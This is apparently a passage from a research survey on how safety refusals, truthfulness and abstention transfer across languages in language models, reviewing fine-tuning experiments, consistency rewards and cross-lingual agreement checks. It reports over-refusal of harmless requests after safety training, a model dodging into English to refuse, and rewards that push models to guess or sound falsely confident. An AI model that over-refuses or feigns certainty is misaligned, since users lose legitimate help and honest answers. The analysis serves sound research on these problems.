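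English-only training worked well for the 8B model, which gave fewer harmful answers in the low-resource languages than after balanced training in all 12 languages. After English-only training, 9.1 percent of the 70B model's answers were still harmful, with rates of 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak, compared with less than 1 percent overall after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures for the 8B model contradict this. Their conclusion that English-only training is not enough fits the 70B results much better than the 8B results.

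These results also show how the transfer ratio can mislead. In English, training cut the share of harmful answers from 74.7 to 0.9 percent for the 8B model and from 81.1 percent to nearly zero for the 70B model. The transfer ratio for the low-resource languages is about 75 percent for both models, but after training the 70B model still gave almost three times as many harmful answers in those languages as the 8B model. Training removed 94 percent of the 8B model's harmful answers in those languages and 87 percent of the 70B model's.

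The balanced set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so part of its advantage for the 70B model may come from quantity. Separate runs allowed a fairer comparison by training the 8B model on the same number of examples in a single language. In 7 of the 11 other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the test language. In Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2 percent of requests after English training and 8.1 percent after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model still gave harmful answers to 35 percent of requests. English examples should not have helped so much in Latvian if refusals depended on separate representations for each language.

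But after English-only training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. Only 47 percent of its answers to requests in the low-resource languages were in the same language as the request, compared with 84 percent before. In Slovak, the figure was 23 percent. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. The 8B model's low share of harmful answers may therefore be partly due to switching languages, probably to English, where its refusals are most reliable.

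The score counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Scores on a multilingual exam barely changed, which shows that the models kept their knowledge, but they might still refuse an innocent question about household chemicals. This omission may matter, because *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) found, in tests in English, French and Greek, that adapting a model to a language made it decline more maths problems in that language, whether or not they were solvable.

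The Llama models had also received safety training before the experiment, possibly in several languages, so the English examples may have restored behavior the models had already learned. This can't be the whole explanation for the 8B model, because Meta's original version gave harmful answers to 18.5 percent of the low-resource requests, far more than after English-only training. The original 70B model gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent, and English-only training did not bring the rate all the way back down to that level.

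### From refusing harm to admitting ignorance

A request for help with a bank robbery is harmful in every language, so a model that refuses it in English should also refuse it in Latvian. Whether a model should admit ignorance depends on what it can recall in the language of the question. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions in English, but only 30 of those 70 in Swahili. English training teaches it to decline the 30 questions that it can't answer in English. Two different things could carry over to Swahili:

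| What the model learned | Correct in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Declined in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| To decline certain questions | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| To decline when it lacks the answer | 30 | 0 | 70 |

A model that learned to decline certain questions declines the same ones in English and Swahili. This is the right behavior for harmful requests, but for abstention it results in 40 wrong answers in Swahili. Good transfer of refusals is therefore weak evidence that abstention would transfer, while poor transfer is stronger evidence that it would not. If the 70B model doesn't reliably refuse a plainly harmful request in Slovenian after English training, it is unlikely to have learned the harder skill of judging its own knowledge in Slovenian.

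To abstain in a new language, a model needs a signal of missing knowledge that works in that language and a habit of acting on the signal. Xiao and colleagues found that such a signal partly carries over from English to Khmer, but their models seldom acted on it in Khmer. Even a habit that carries over perfectly can fail if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. For example, a model might learn in English to answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. Zhou and colleagues found LLaMA3 mostly underconfident outside English, so the same rule would probably make it refuse too often in other languages.

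English training may not supply the missing facts either. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on English material from a specialist field did not carry over well to answers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It found that 85 percent of answers in English were free of hallucinations, compared with 24 percent in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor more training data closed the gap. A model trained this way would have to abstain much more often in Tamil than in English for the answers it does give to be equally reliable.

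Preferences for helpful answers are an even weaker substitute for honesty than refusals, because they can favour dishonesty. Human raters in English have preferred answers without expressions of doubt, and a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers higher. If that preference carries over to other languages, it could make a model sound more certain in languages where it is wrong more often.

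## What training data in several languages changes

Where English examples don't carry over, developers can add training data in other languages. Two experiments measured how such data affects a model's factual answers. One trained models to translate factual text and got better results with three languages than with eight. The other compared ways of teaching models the same facts in 12 languages. Neither taught a model to say "I don't know", which requires a different kind of data.

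### MTruthfulQA and FaMSS

*Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, by Weihao Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced a test, MTruthfulQA, and a training method, FaMSS (Fact-aware Multilingual Selective Synergy). To create the test, the researchers used GPT-4 to translate TruthfulQA's questions and answers into French, German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Arabic. A translation counted as accurate if at least two of three native speakers approved it. On average, 96.4 percent passed, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand.

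One judge model marks whether each written answer is truthful, and another marks whether it is informative. The main score is the share of answers that are both. The truthfulness judge agreed with human annotators about 92 percent of the time on average and 87 percent of the time in Thai.

With the FaMSS training data, the model learns to translate English text into other languages, mostly Wikipedia passages on subjects such as history, geography and science. Each passage includes some of the surrounding paragraph, which adds factual detail. The data also includes 997 general sentences per language, and some English Wikipedia text to keep the model from forgetting what it knows. It contains no questions or examples of honest answers. The researchers expected translation practice to bring the activations of different languages closer together, so that the model could use what it learned from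 English text when answering in German or Arabic.

To choose the languages, they measured how far apart each pair was inside the model. For $M$ sentences available in languages $a$ and $b$, the distance is

$$D(a,b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert h_m^a - h_m^b\rVert^2$$

Here $h_m^a$ is the model's average activation for sentence $m$ in language $a$, at the layer where the languages are closest overall (layer 14 in Google's Gemma 7B). The researchers merged neighbouring languages into three groups. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each language $l$ and added up how much closer this brought every language $l'$ to English:

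$$TC(l) = \sum_{l'}\big[D_{\text{before}}(\text{English}, l') - D_{\text{after } l}(\text{English}, l')\big]$$

The language with the highest total in each group went into the training set. This produced German, Chinese and Arabic.

### Three languages against eight

The table shows results for Gemma 7B, a base model.

| Truthful and informative answers (%) | Before training | Arabic only | German, Chinese and Arabic | All eight languages |
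|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.7 | 30.8 | 37.8 | 29.0 |
| German | 19.7 | 25.3 | 45.9 | 26.6 |
| Chinese | 27.8 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| Arabic | 19.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 19.3 |
| French | 17.7 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| Spanish | 17.1 | 19.8 | 23.6 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 21.5 | 24.1 | 30.8 | 19.5 |
| Japanese | 34.6 | 34.6 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Thai | 15.8 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Average | 22.2 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 26.3 |

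Training that included the three selected languages raised the score by an average of 15 points in those languages, 12 in English and 6 in the five languages without any training examples. No run used English text alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the English Wikipedia passages would have raised the score by themselves.

Weihao Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result with eight languages to interference. When they trained Gemma on French, for example, French moved closer to English but Chinese moved further away. The amount of data may matter too. The full collection has about two and a half times as many translation examples as the selected one, and they note that too much fine-tuning data can make a model forget facts. Training on all eight languages with the same total number of examples would separate the two explanations.

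Some of the differences also look erratic. Adding Japanese to the three selected languages lowered the German score from 45.9 to 36.5, and then adding Spanish raised it to 43.1. Without German, the three-language set's average lead over the full set falls from about 5.5 points to 3.8.

Most of Gemma's gain came from more informative answers. The share of informative answers rose from 42.9 to 55.7 percent, while the share of truthful answers fell from 78.9 to 75.8 percent. In German, informative answers rose by 27 points and truthful answers fell by 1. Gemma therefore made more false statements after training, although the share of its informative answers that were true rose from about 52 to 57 percent. If some of its earlier evasive replies reflected real uncertainty, training may have removed those replies along with the unhelpful ones.

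The other two base models gained less. LLaMA 3 8B rose from 31.5 to 37.4 percent and Mistral 7B from 28.5 to 31.0 percent. FaMSS raised LLaMA's score more than ordinary post-training did, but raised Mistral's much less. Without FaMSS, the instruct version of LLaMA 3 8B scored 33.3 percent and an instruct version of Mistral 7B scored 47.1 percent.

### Teaching 58,807 facts in 12 languages

For PolyFact, von Rad and colleagues took facts such as who directed a film or where someone died from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They used Gemma 3 27B to turn each fact into a four-option question in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, German, Japanese and Swahili. They started with 100,113 facts and kept 58,807 after removing ambiguous or faulty ones.

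In one check, the researchers found that picking whichever option was most often correct elsewhere in the dataset gave the right answer to 70 percent of the test questions. This shortcut works equally well in every language, so a model that learned it would have looked both accurate and consistent. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, the shortcut's score fell to 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Language models did most of the reviewing and people checked samples, so PolyFact's translations had less human checking than MTruthfulQA's.

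The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, the mostly English OLMo 2 and the multilingual Qwen 2.5, and compared four methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model the correct answer in each language separately. CM-Align instead trains the model to match its own English answers in every language. Direct consistency optimization (DCO), introduced in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, also works without correct answers, but it combines the model's probabilities in two languages. For a question in Swahili, the new target probability of an answer $y$ is

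$$p_{\text{target}}(y) \propto p_{\text{Swahili}}(y)\cdot p_{\text{English}}(y)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight English gets.

The fourth method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For each fact, the model produces eight sets of 12 answers, one answer per language. The reward for a set is

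$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + b$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the correct option, 0 for another listed option and −0.5 for anything else. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all 12 answers are correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers correctly in nine languages, picks a wrong option in Bengali and Swahili, and writes something that isn't on the list in Japanese:

| Answers to one fact | Reward |
|---|---|
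| Correct in all 12 languages | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Correct in 11, wrong option in 1 | 11 |
| Correct in 9, wrong option in 2, off the list in 1 | 9 + 0 − 0.5 = 8.5 |
| The same wrong option in all 12 | 0 |
| Different wrong options across the 12 | 0 |

The researchers pool the results from all languages when they calculate the average. Training therefore concentrates on facts that the model answers inconsistently.

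### Which method won

Besides PolyFact's own test, the researchers used KLAR, a set of factual questions without answer options. KLAR covers seven of the training languages and ten others, including Greek, Korean and Turkish. All figures in the table are percentages calculated from the reported changes.

| | Accuracy, 9 high-resource languages | Accuracy, 3 low-resource languages | Correct in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 | RankC | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, unseen languages |
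|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before | 46.7 | 37.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| SFT | 50.8 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 56.7 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| DCO | 47.6 | 39.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 63.2 | 30.9 | 17.3 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 38.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 58.9 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 38.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 57.2 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, before | 54.2 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT | 61.1 | 48.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 65.7 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
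| DCO | 59.4 | 48.1 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 68.3 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 44.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 59.4 | 45.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

SFT was best or tied for best on accuracy, and DCO was best on consistency. When questions had no answer options, CM-Align worked best with OLMo, and GRPO worked best with Qwen, in both trained and unseen languages. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that English answers are a good guide for a mostly English model, whereas a multilingual model benefits more from pooling rewards across languages.

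GRPO improved OLMo 70 percent as much in unseen languages as in trained ones, and Qwen 87 percent as much. Much of the improvement therefore transferred, but it did not necessarily reflect better recall. Before training, OLMo often answered with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and most of its improvement came from producing fewer such answers.

None of the methods clearly improved scores on Global-MMLU, a harder multilingual exam, and several lowered them. However, in the study that introduced DCO, using it to train Qwen 2.5 14B on 390 economics questions raised consistency by about 11 points in other subjects, including anatomy and maths.

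Continued pretraining on parallel text was much less successful. The researchers trained both models to predict transcripts of TED talks, with translations of each passage placed one after another. This made OLMo's answers to PolyFact slightly more consistent but hardly changed their accuracy. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 5 points in the high-resource languages. On KLAR, OLMo's scores fell by 7.5 points in trained languages and 5 in unseen ones, while Qwen's fell by 9 and 12. SFT, DCO and GRPO all gave lower KLAR scores after this step than without it. FaMSS also used parallel text but improved written answers. Its passages contained many facts, and each example included a clear instruction to translate, whereas the TED format may have taught the models to keep switching languages.

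### What changed inside the model

When OLMo answers a question in Spanish, the correct answer can rank high in English in the later layers, but its Spanish form never becomes the most likely word. In one example, "London" ranked high but "Londres" did not. Wang and colleagues found the same late failure in LLaMA2. After GRPO, the Spanish word overtook the English one in OLMo's later layers.

The researchers also looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. They calculated how often each neuron was active in each language, scaled these frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

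$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{12} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language and about 2.48 if it is equally active in all 12. The researchers called the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy language-specific. After GRPO, the number of these neurons associated with English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number associated with Swahili fell from 337 to 232. SFT hardly changed either figure.

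Von Rad and colleagues link GRPO to less language specialisation and more sharing between languages. The neuron counts are weak evidence for this, because the method always selects the same share of neurons. An increase for English therefore forces a decrease elsewhere, even if the model is as specialised overall as before. A second measure, based on attention heads, fits their view better. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Up to half of the heads that mattered most for particular languages were in the first layer before training, compared with only about a fifth after GRPO. The researchers didn't switch off any neurons or heads, so they can't say whether these changes caused the better answers.

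### When agreement rewards a mistake

A reward for consistency can make a model repeat the same mistake in every language. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) describes a method in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share among the model's answers in all languages. If the model names Toronto as Canada's capital in nine languages and Ottawa in three, the reward is $\log 0.75 = -0.29$ for each "Toronto" and $\log 0.25 = -1.39$ for each "Ottawa". Training therefore pushes the model towards answering "Toronto" in all 12 languages.

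Elhady and colleagues used this reward only for maths. Three sizes of Qwen 2.5 gained 7.8 to 21.7 points on average, although the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse in Swahili. The method suits maths because wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers, so the correct answer often gets the most votes. Popular misconceptions are harder because a model may have learned the same false claim in most of its languages.

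*CALM* (2025) also relies on a majority vote, training the model to prefer the answer it gives in most languages. In its own tests, the vote was more accurate than the answers in any single language. But when *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* compared methods on exam questions, CALM lowered accuracy outside English for three of five models, by 5 points in the worst case. The latter paper suggests that near-random answers in low-resource languages make the majority vote less reliable. The comparison left out Swahili and Yoruba, the weakest languages, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

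Using English as the reference avoids the vote but spreads any English mistakes. *Think Natively* (2025), for example, rewards reasoning in other languages for matching the model's English reasoning, which it treats as a "reliable teacher". DCO has the same weakness, as this invented example with $\beta = 1$ shows:

| Probability (%) | Ottawa | Toronto | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, before training | 30 | 50 | 20 |
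| English, if mostly right | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Resulting target for Swahili | 51 | 43 | 6 |
| English, if mostly wrong | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Resulting target for Swahili | 14 | 81 | 5 |

DCO often improves accuracy anyway, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and answers in a language where the model is uncertain have little influence on the combined probabilities. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the average entropy of the answer probabilities was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

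The choice of $\beta$ can still reduce accuracy. In an experiment with English and Swahili, giving Swahili the greater influence raised consistency by about 10 points but lowered English accuracy by almost 12. Giving English the greater influence raised consistency by 7 points and Swahili accuracy by 4, without lowering English accuracy.

In PolyFact, the share of facts that OLMo answered correctly in all 12 languages rose by 4.7 percentage points after DCO, but the share it answered with the same wrong answer in all 12 also rose, by 2.6 points. Over a third of the additional agreement was therefore on wrong answers, compared with about a sixth for Qwen.

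GRPO avoids this by giving wrong answers zero reward, whether or not they match across languages, and adding a bonus only when the answers in every language are correct. The number of shared mistakes did not rise for either model with GRPO or SFT, so the known correct answers probably protect the model more than the bonus does. Those answers come from Wikidata, and if one is wrong, GRPO rewards the model for repeating the mistake in all 12 languages.

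### Making honesty data in other languages

PolyFact's reward discourages a model from saying "I don't know". That reply is not among the four options, so it loses half a point, while a random guess gains a quarter of a point on average. A model trained this way may become more truthful, but it will probably also learn never to admit ignorance. Teaching it to admit ignorance requires examples in which "I don't know" is the right reply.

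Translation is the cheapest way to get data in several languages, and it provides the same questions in each one. In tests, machine translation changed average scores very little, and translated samples have helped with calibration. But translated questions keep the topics of the English originals, and errors in names can make a question unanswerable. PolyFact, for example, reports names translated by their literal meaning, with the highest error rate in Swahili.

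Native speakers can write more natural questions about local subjects, but this is slow and expensive, and training on their questions doesn't always improve a model. Native speakers wrote the questions in NoMIRACL, yet training on its examples made Llama 3 worse, on average, at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Templates are a compromise that *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used for safety training. A language model replaced the harmful words in each English request with placeholders, such as one for an illegal substance, and translated the rest. It then filled the placeholders with other harmful terms, names from the local culture or harmless terms. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests.

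The harmless versions show the model what not to refuse. Native or fluent speakers who reviewed the labels agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" ones but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced harmful replies but often increased refusals of harmless requests. For OLMo 3 7B, harmful replies on one test fell from 21.5 to 4.3 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 28.4 percent. Further training on preferences reduced those refusals to 19.8 percent. Results improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those it included.

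The same approach could work for honesty data. Developers could fill a template such as "When was the bridge in [town] built?" with famous and obscure towns from each country, producing similar questions, some that a model can answer and some that it can't.

The labels would need more work. Neuwinger and colleagues decided whether each English request was harmful and gave every version derived from it the same label. They acknowledge that a local name can make a request more serious than its label suggests. "I don't know" labels are harder to share across languages, because a model may know the answer in one language but not another.

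### Labels for what a model knows

For English, *R-Tuning* tests which questions a model can answer and labels the training examples accordingly. It attributes hallucination partly to ordinary fine-tuning, which makes models complete answers they don't know. Translating the labels can bring this problem back. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Can answer in Swahili | Can't answer in Swahili |
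|---|---|---|
| Can answer in English | 25 | 35 |
| Can't answer in English | 5 | 35 |

If developers translate the English labels, the Swahili data will contain 60 examples with an answer and 40 with "I don't know". The model can't recall the answer in Swahili for 35 of the 60, so training on them teaches it to give a definite name or date even when it recalls nothing. In 5 of the other 40, it learns to decline a question it could have answered. These questions are most likely to be about local facts that Swahili texts cover better than English ones.

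The 35 answers would also teach the model those particular facts. But users will ask it many other questions in Swahili, and the habit of always giving an answer would affect its responses to all of them.

To set labels separately, developers would ask the model each question several times in every language and check the answers. If $c$ of $n$ answers to question $q$ in language $\ell$ are correct, a simple rule is

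$$\text{label}(q,\ell) = \begin{cases}\text{the correct answer} & \text{if } c/n > 0.5\\ \text{"I don't know"} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same question could then have an answer as its label in English and "I don't know" in Swahili. This rule works with translated questions, questions originally written in each language, and questions built from templates, but it requires reliable grading in every language. If the model answers incorrectly because a name was mistranslated, the label will be "I don't know" even though the model could have answered correctly with the right name.

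Labelling a question "I don't know" in Swahili may also be a mistake if the model knows the answer in English, because training might help it recall the fact in Swahili too. Developers could train for recall first and then set the labels, since recall training changes what the model can answer. In PolyFact, SFT raised Qwen's accuracy in Swahili from 34.7 to 40.5 percent, so some labels set before that training would have been out of date.

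Better recall would not remove the need for separate labels. *CCL-XCoT* trained models to align their languages and reason in a high-resource language. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, but only 41 to 54 percent of answers in Malay and Tamil were free of hallucinations. Xiao and colleagues found that models' internal signs of what they know differ between languages.

Researchers don't seem to have published a training experiment with separate labels for each language. One could train two copies of a model on the same Swahili questions, giving one copy translated labels and the other labels based on its own Swahili answers. If the argument above is right, the copy with translated labels will guess more often on new questions it can't answer in Swahili.

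## Comparing answers across languages to catch errors

Developers can also check a model's answers without retraining it by asking the same question in several languages and treating a mismatch as a warning. Feng and colleagues had models comment on an answer in related languages, whereas in two methods called MKA and Rowen, models answer the question again.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers in English are right. Someone then asks the same questions in Korean, and the new answers match 80 percent of the right English answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. That gives 56 right answers with a match and 6 wrong ones, so an answer with a match has about a 90 percent chance of being right. Of the 38 answers without a match, 14 are right, or about 37 percent. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right, and right and wrong answers find a match with probabilities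 $a$ and $b$, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The result depends heavily on $b$. If the model makes many of the same mistakes in Korean, so that 60 percent of its wrong answers find a match, a match raises the chance that an answer is right only from 70 to about 76 percent. Translation errors cause a different problem, shown in the last row of the table, where they eliminate half of all matches.

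| | Right answers with a match | Wrong answers with a match | All answers with a match | Right, if there is a match | Right, if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate errors | 80% | 20% | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| Shared errors | 80% | 60% | 74% | 76% | 54% |
| Separate errors, poor translation | 40% | 10% | 31% | 90% | 61% |

When translation is poor, matches are much rarer but as informative as before. A model that answered only when it found a match would decline to answer 69 of the 100 questions, including 42 it had answered correctly.

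Adding languages helps only if their errors are also independent of each other. In that case, if a third language with the same rates agrees, the chance that the answer is right rises to 97 percent.

### MKA step by step

Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used agreement to decide when a model should abstain. The name stands for Multilingual Knowledge Abstention, and the method has five steps:

1. NLLB, the open translation model, translates a multiple-choice question and its options into a set of auxiliary languages.
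2. The model answers each version separately.
3. NLLB translates the answers back into the original language.
4. A program compares the spelling of the answers and selects the one most similar, on average, to all of them.
5. The program calculates a confidence score for that answer. If the score is below a cutoff, the model abstains.

The score measures how close the other answers are in meaning to the selected one. With $n$ answers, it is

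$$c = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq s} w_i \cos(e_s, e_i)$$

Here $e_s$ is the embedding of the selected answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $e_i$ is the embedding of another answer. The cosine is 1 for answers with the same embedding. The weight $w_i$ is 1.5 if the cosine is above 0.8 and 1 otherwise, so a few close matches can count for more than many loose ones. Because of this extra weight, the score isn't a probability.

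One of Duwal's examples asks which part of the brain is least developed at birth (the cortex). The German, Chinese and Portuguese answers were translated into English as "the cortex", but the French one became "[Cortex] What is it?" and the Spanish one became "crust", because *corteza* can mean either "cortex" or "crust". The three exact matches were enough for a confidence of 1.00, so the model answered.

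Duwal tested five models, Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Gemma 2, with three sets of six auxiliary languages. The high-resource set was English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese. The middle set was Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, and the low-resource set was Telugu, Nepali, Maithili, Bhojpuri, Yoruba and Zulu. For each model, Duwal chose the cutoff, between 0.58 and 0.70, that gave the best average result on the test questions themselves. This makes the results look slightly better than they would on new questions.

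### Gains and losses with MKA

The test used 200 exam questions in each of six languages. Duwal's main measure, effective accuracy, multiplies the share of good decisions by the share of questions answered:

$$\text{effective accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers given} + \text{wrong answers withheld}}{\text{all questions}} \times \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}$$

For a model that never abstains, this is its ordinary accuracy. The table compares the best model without MKA to the best combination of model and auxiliary languages using MKA.

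| Effective accuracy (%) | Without MKA | With MKA | Best auxiliary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.0 | 71.6 | High-resource |
| Indonesian | 43.5 | 52.8 | High-resource |
| Bengali | 24.5 | 42.0 | Low-resource |
| Swahili | 28.5 | 34.2 | Middle |
| Japanese | 51.5 | 45.5 | High-resource |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 29.4 | High-resource |

Duwal reports a 71.2 percent improvement for Bengali, relative to a very low starting point. Without MKA, Gemma 2 2B got only 5.5 percent of the Bengali questions right, although guessing among four options should give about 25 percent. The grading probably rejected many usable answers, because it required a close match in meaning to the reference answer. Some of the gain may come from avoiding this problem, since MKA had the models answer in other languages.

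A model can also raise its score on this measure by abstaining at random if it is right less than a third of the time. A model that would get every question wrong, but abstained on a random half, would score $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25 percent. All 15 MKA scores in Yoruba are between 24 and 29 percent, so they are weak evidence of any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Bengali, random abstention could raise the best score without MKA from 24.5 to about 28 percent, which is well below 42 percent.

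The English gain is more convincing, because random abstention would lower the score of a model that is right 62 percent of the time. Part of the gain may still come from combining six answers instead of using one, and Duwal doesn't separate that effect from the effect of abstaining on the right questions.

Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor translation. On a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, NLLB scores 13.8 from English into Yoruba, compared with 37.9 into Swahili. Auxiliary languages with weak translation also lowered scores on English questions. Gemma 2 27B scored 47.9 percent on these questions with the low-resource set, compared with 62 percent without MKA.

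Translation doesn't explain the loss in Japanese as easily, which varied by model. Aya fell from 51.5 to at most 36 percent, while Gemma 2 27B stayed at about 45 percent and Gemma 2 9B rose from 28.5 to 42.5 percent.

### Rowen and the decision to look something up

A model that finds its answers in conflict can search for information instead of abstaining. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, built a system called Rowen that does this with ChatGPT. The model first reasons through a question and gives an answer. It then writes six rewordings of the question in English, translates each into Chinese, and answers all twelve versions. For each pair, the model judges whether the English and Chinese answers mean the same. The consistency score is the share of pairs that do:

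$$Z = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

$C_j$ is 1 if the two answers in pair $j$ match and 0 otherwise. If the score is below 0.6, Rowen searches the web and ChatGPT revises its answer using the results. Four matching pairs give a score of 0.67, so Rowen keeps the first answer, while three give 0.5 and lead to a search.

Another version compares ChatGPT's answers with those of a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and a third combines both checks. Ding and colleagues tested them on TruthfulQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. They also used two English-only checks, SelfCheckGPT and SAC³, to decide when to search. SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers to the same question, and SAC³ compares answers to reworded questions.

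| What triggers a search | TruthfulQA, truthful (%) | StrategyQA, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ChatGPT alone) | 47.9 | 61.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 53.1 | 69.5 |
| SAC³, best version | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| Rowen, second model | 56.3 | 72.4 |
| Rowen, Chinese | 57.4 | 74.0 |
| Rowen, both | 59.3 | 75.6 |

Adding the Chinese check to the second model raised scores by about 3 points on each test. But the combined check was a weak detector on TruthfulQA, where it judged 59 percent of the answers correctly. Flagging every answer would have been correct about 52 percent of the time if ChatGPT's first answers were as truthful as its ordinary ones.

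On TruthfulQA, Rowen scored 57.4 percent with Chinese, 52.3 with French and 50.6 with German. Ding and colleagues attribute the higher score with Chinese to its greater cultural distance from English. German text may repeat more of the misconceptions found in English. But ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers may also have differed more often, which would have triggered more searches. Setting a separate threshold for each language, so that Rowen searched equally often with all three, would show whether a difference between the English and Chinese answers is a better sign of error.

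### Other languages or more samples

Asking a question in 13 languages takes about as much compute as asking it 13 times in one, so a fair test gives both methods the same amount of compute. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They used the ECLeKTic questions and CLIKE, a set of about 18,000 questions in 13 languages on topics that have Wikipedia articles in all 13. The model translates a question, answers it in another language and translates the answer back. The table shows their detailed results, using whichever method of choosing the final answer worked best.

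| Questions answered correctly (%) | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| One answer after reasoning in the question's language | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| 13 such answers | 64.0 | 50.6 |
| One answer through each language | 72.3 | 54.0 |
| One answer through a language the model chooses | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| 13 answers through languages the model chooses | 75.0 | 59.3 |

Sampling answers in different languages beat sampling repeatedly in the question's language by about 8 points on CLIKE and 3 on ECLeKTic. Translation adds some tokens to each answer, but Diskind and colleagues found that the multilingual methods still did better at every token budget. A single answer was better than 13 answers in the question's language if the model first chose a language based on where the fact likely came from.

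This test measures the accuracy of the final answer, not how well disagreement identifies errors. It does limit how often the answers could agree and be wrong, since that requires all of them to be wrong. On CLIKE, every answer was wrong for 24 percent of questions with 13 samples in one language and for 14 percent with samples in different languages. On ECLeKTic, the figures were 28 and 21 percent. No published study seems to have directly compared the two methods as error detectors using the same amount of compute.

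Repeated sampling can be a very poor way to detect errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68 percent of one group of confident errors persisted when instruct models answered ten more times. If right answers always persisted and 68 percent of wrong ones did, getting the same answer each time from a model that is right 70 percent of the time would raise the chance that the answer is right only to 77 percent. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 95 percent, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 52 to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. The entropy of the model's final layer did better, at 69 to 73 percent.

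Elhady and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each maths problem in each language from Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that answers agreed more within a language than across languages. This extra variation across languages gives more chances to notice an error, but also more false alarms. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) instead adds answers from a second model, whose errors may also be less correlated with the first model's.

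### Errors shared through English

Models often draw on English when they answer in other languages, so the answers may not be independent. For example, Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. The model named the University of Buenos Aires, a likely guess for an Argentine lawyer, when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish. If it had relied on the same English association in German, Hindi and Chinese, its answers in those languages would have matched the wrong English answer.

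Diskind and colleagues found that using several languages made the model's final answers 6 points more consistent than the gain in accuracy would predict, which they count as an improvement. But the extra consistency must come mostly from pairs of wrong answers that now match, because two right answers nearly always match already and a right and a wrong one almost never do. This makes comparing those final answers across languages less useful for catching errors. Training a model with consistency as a reward could have the same effect.

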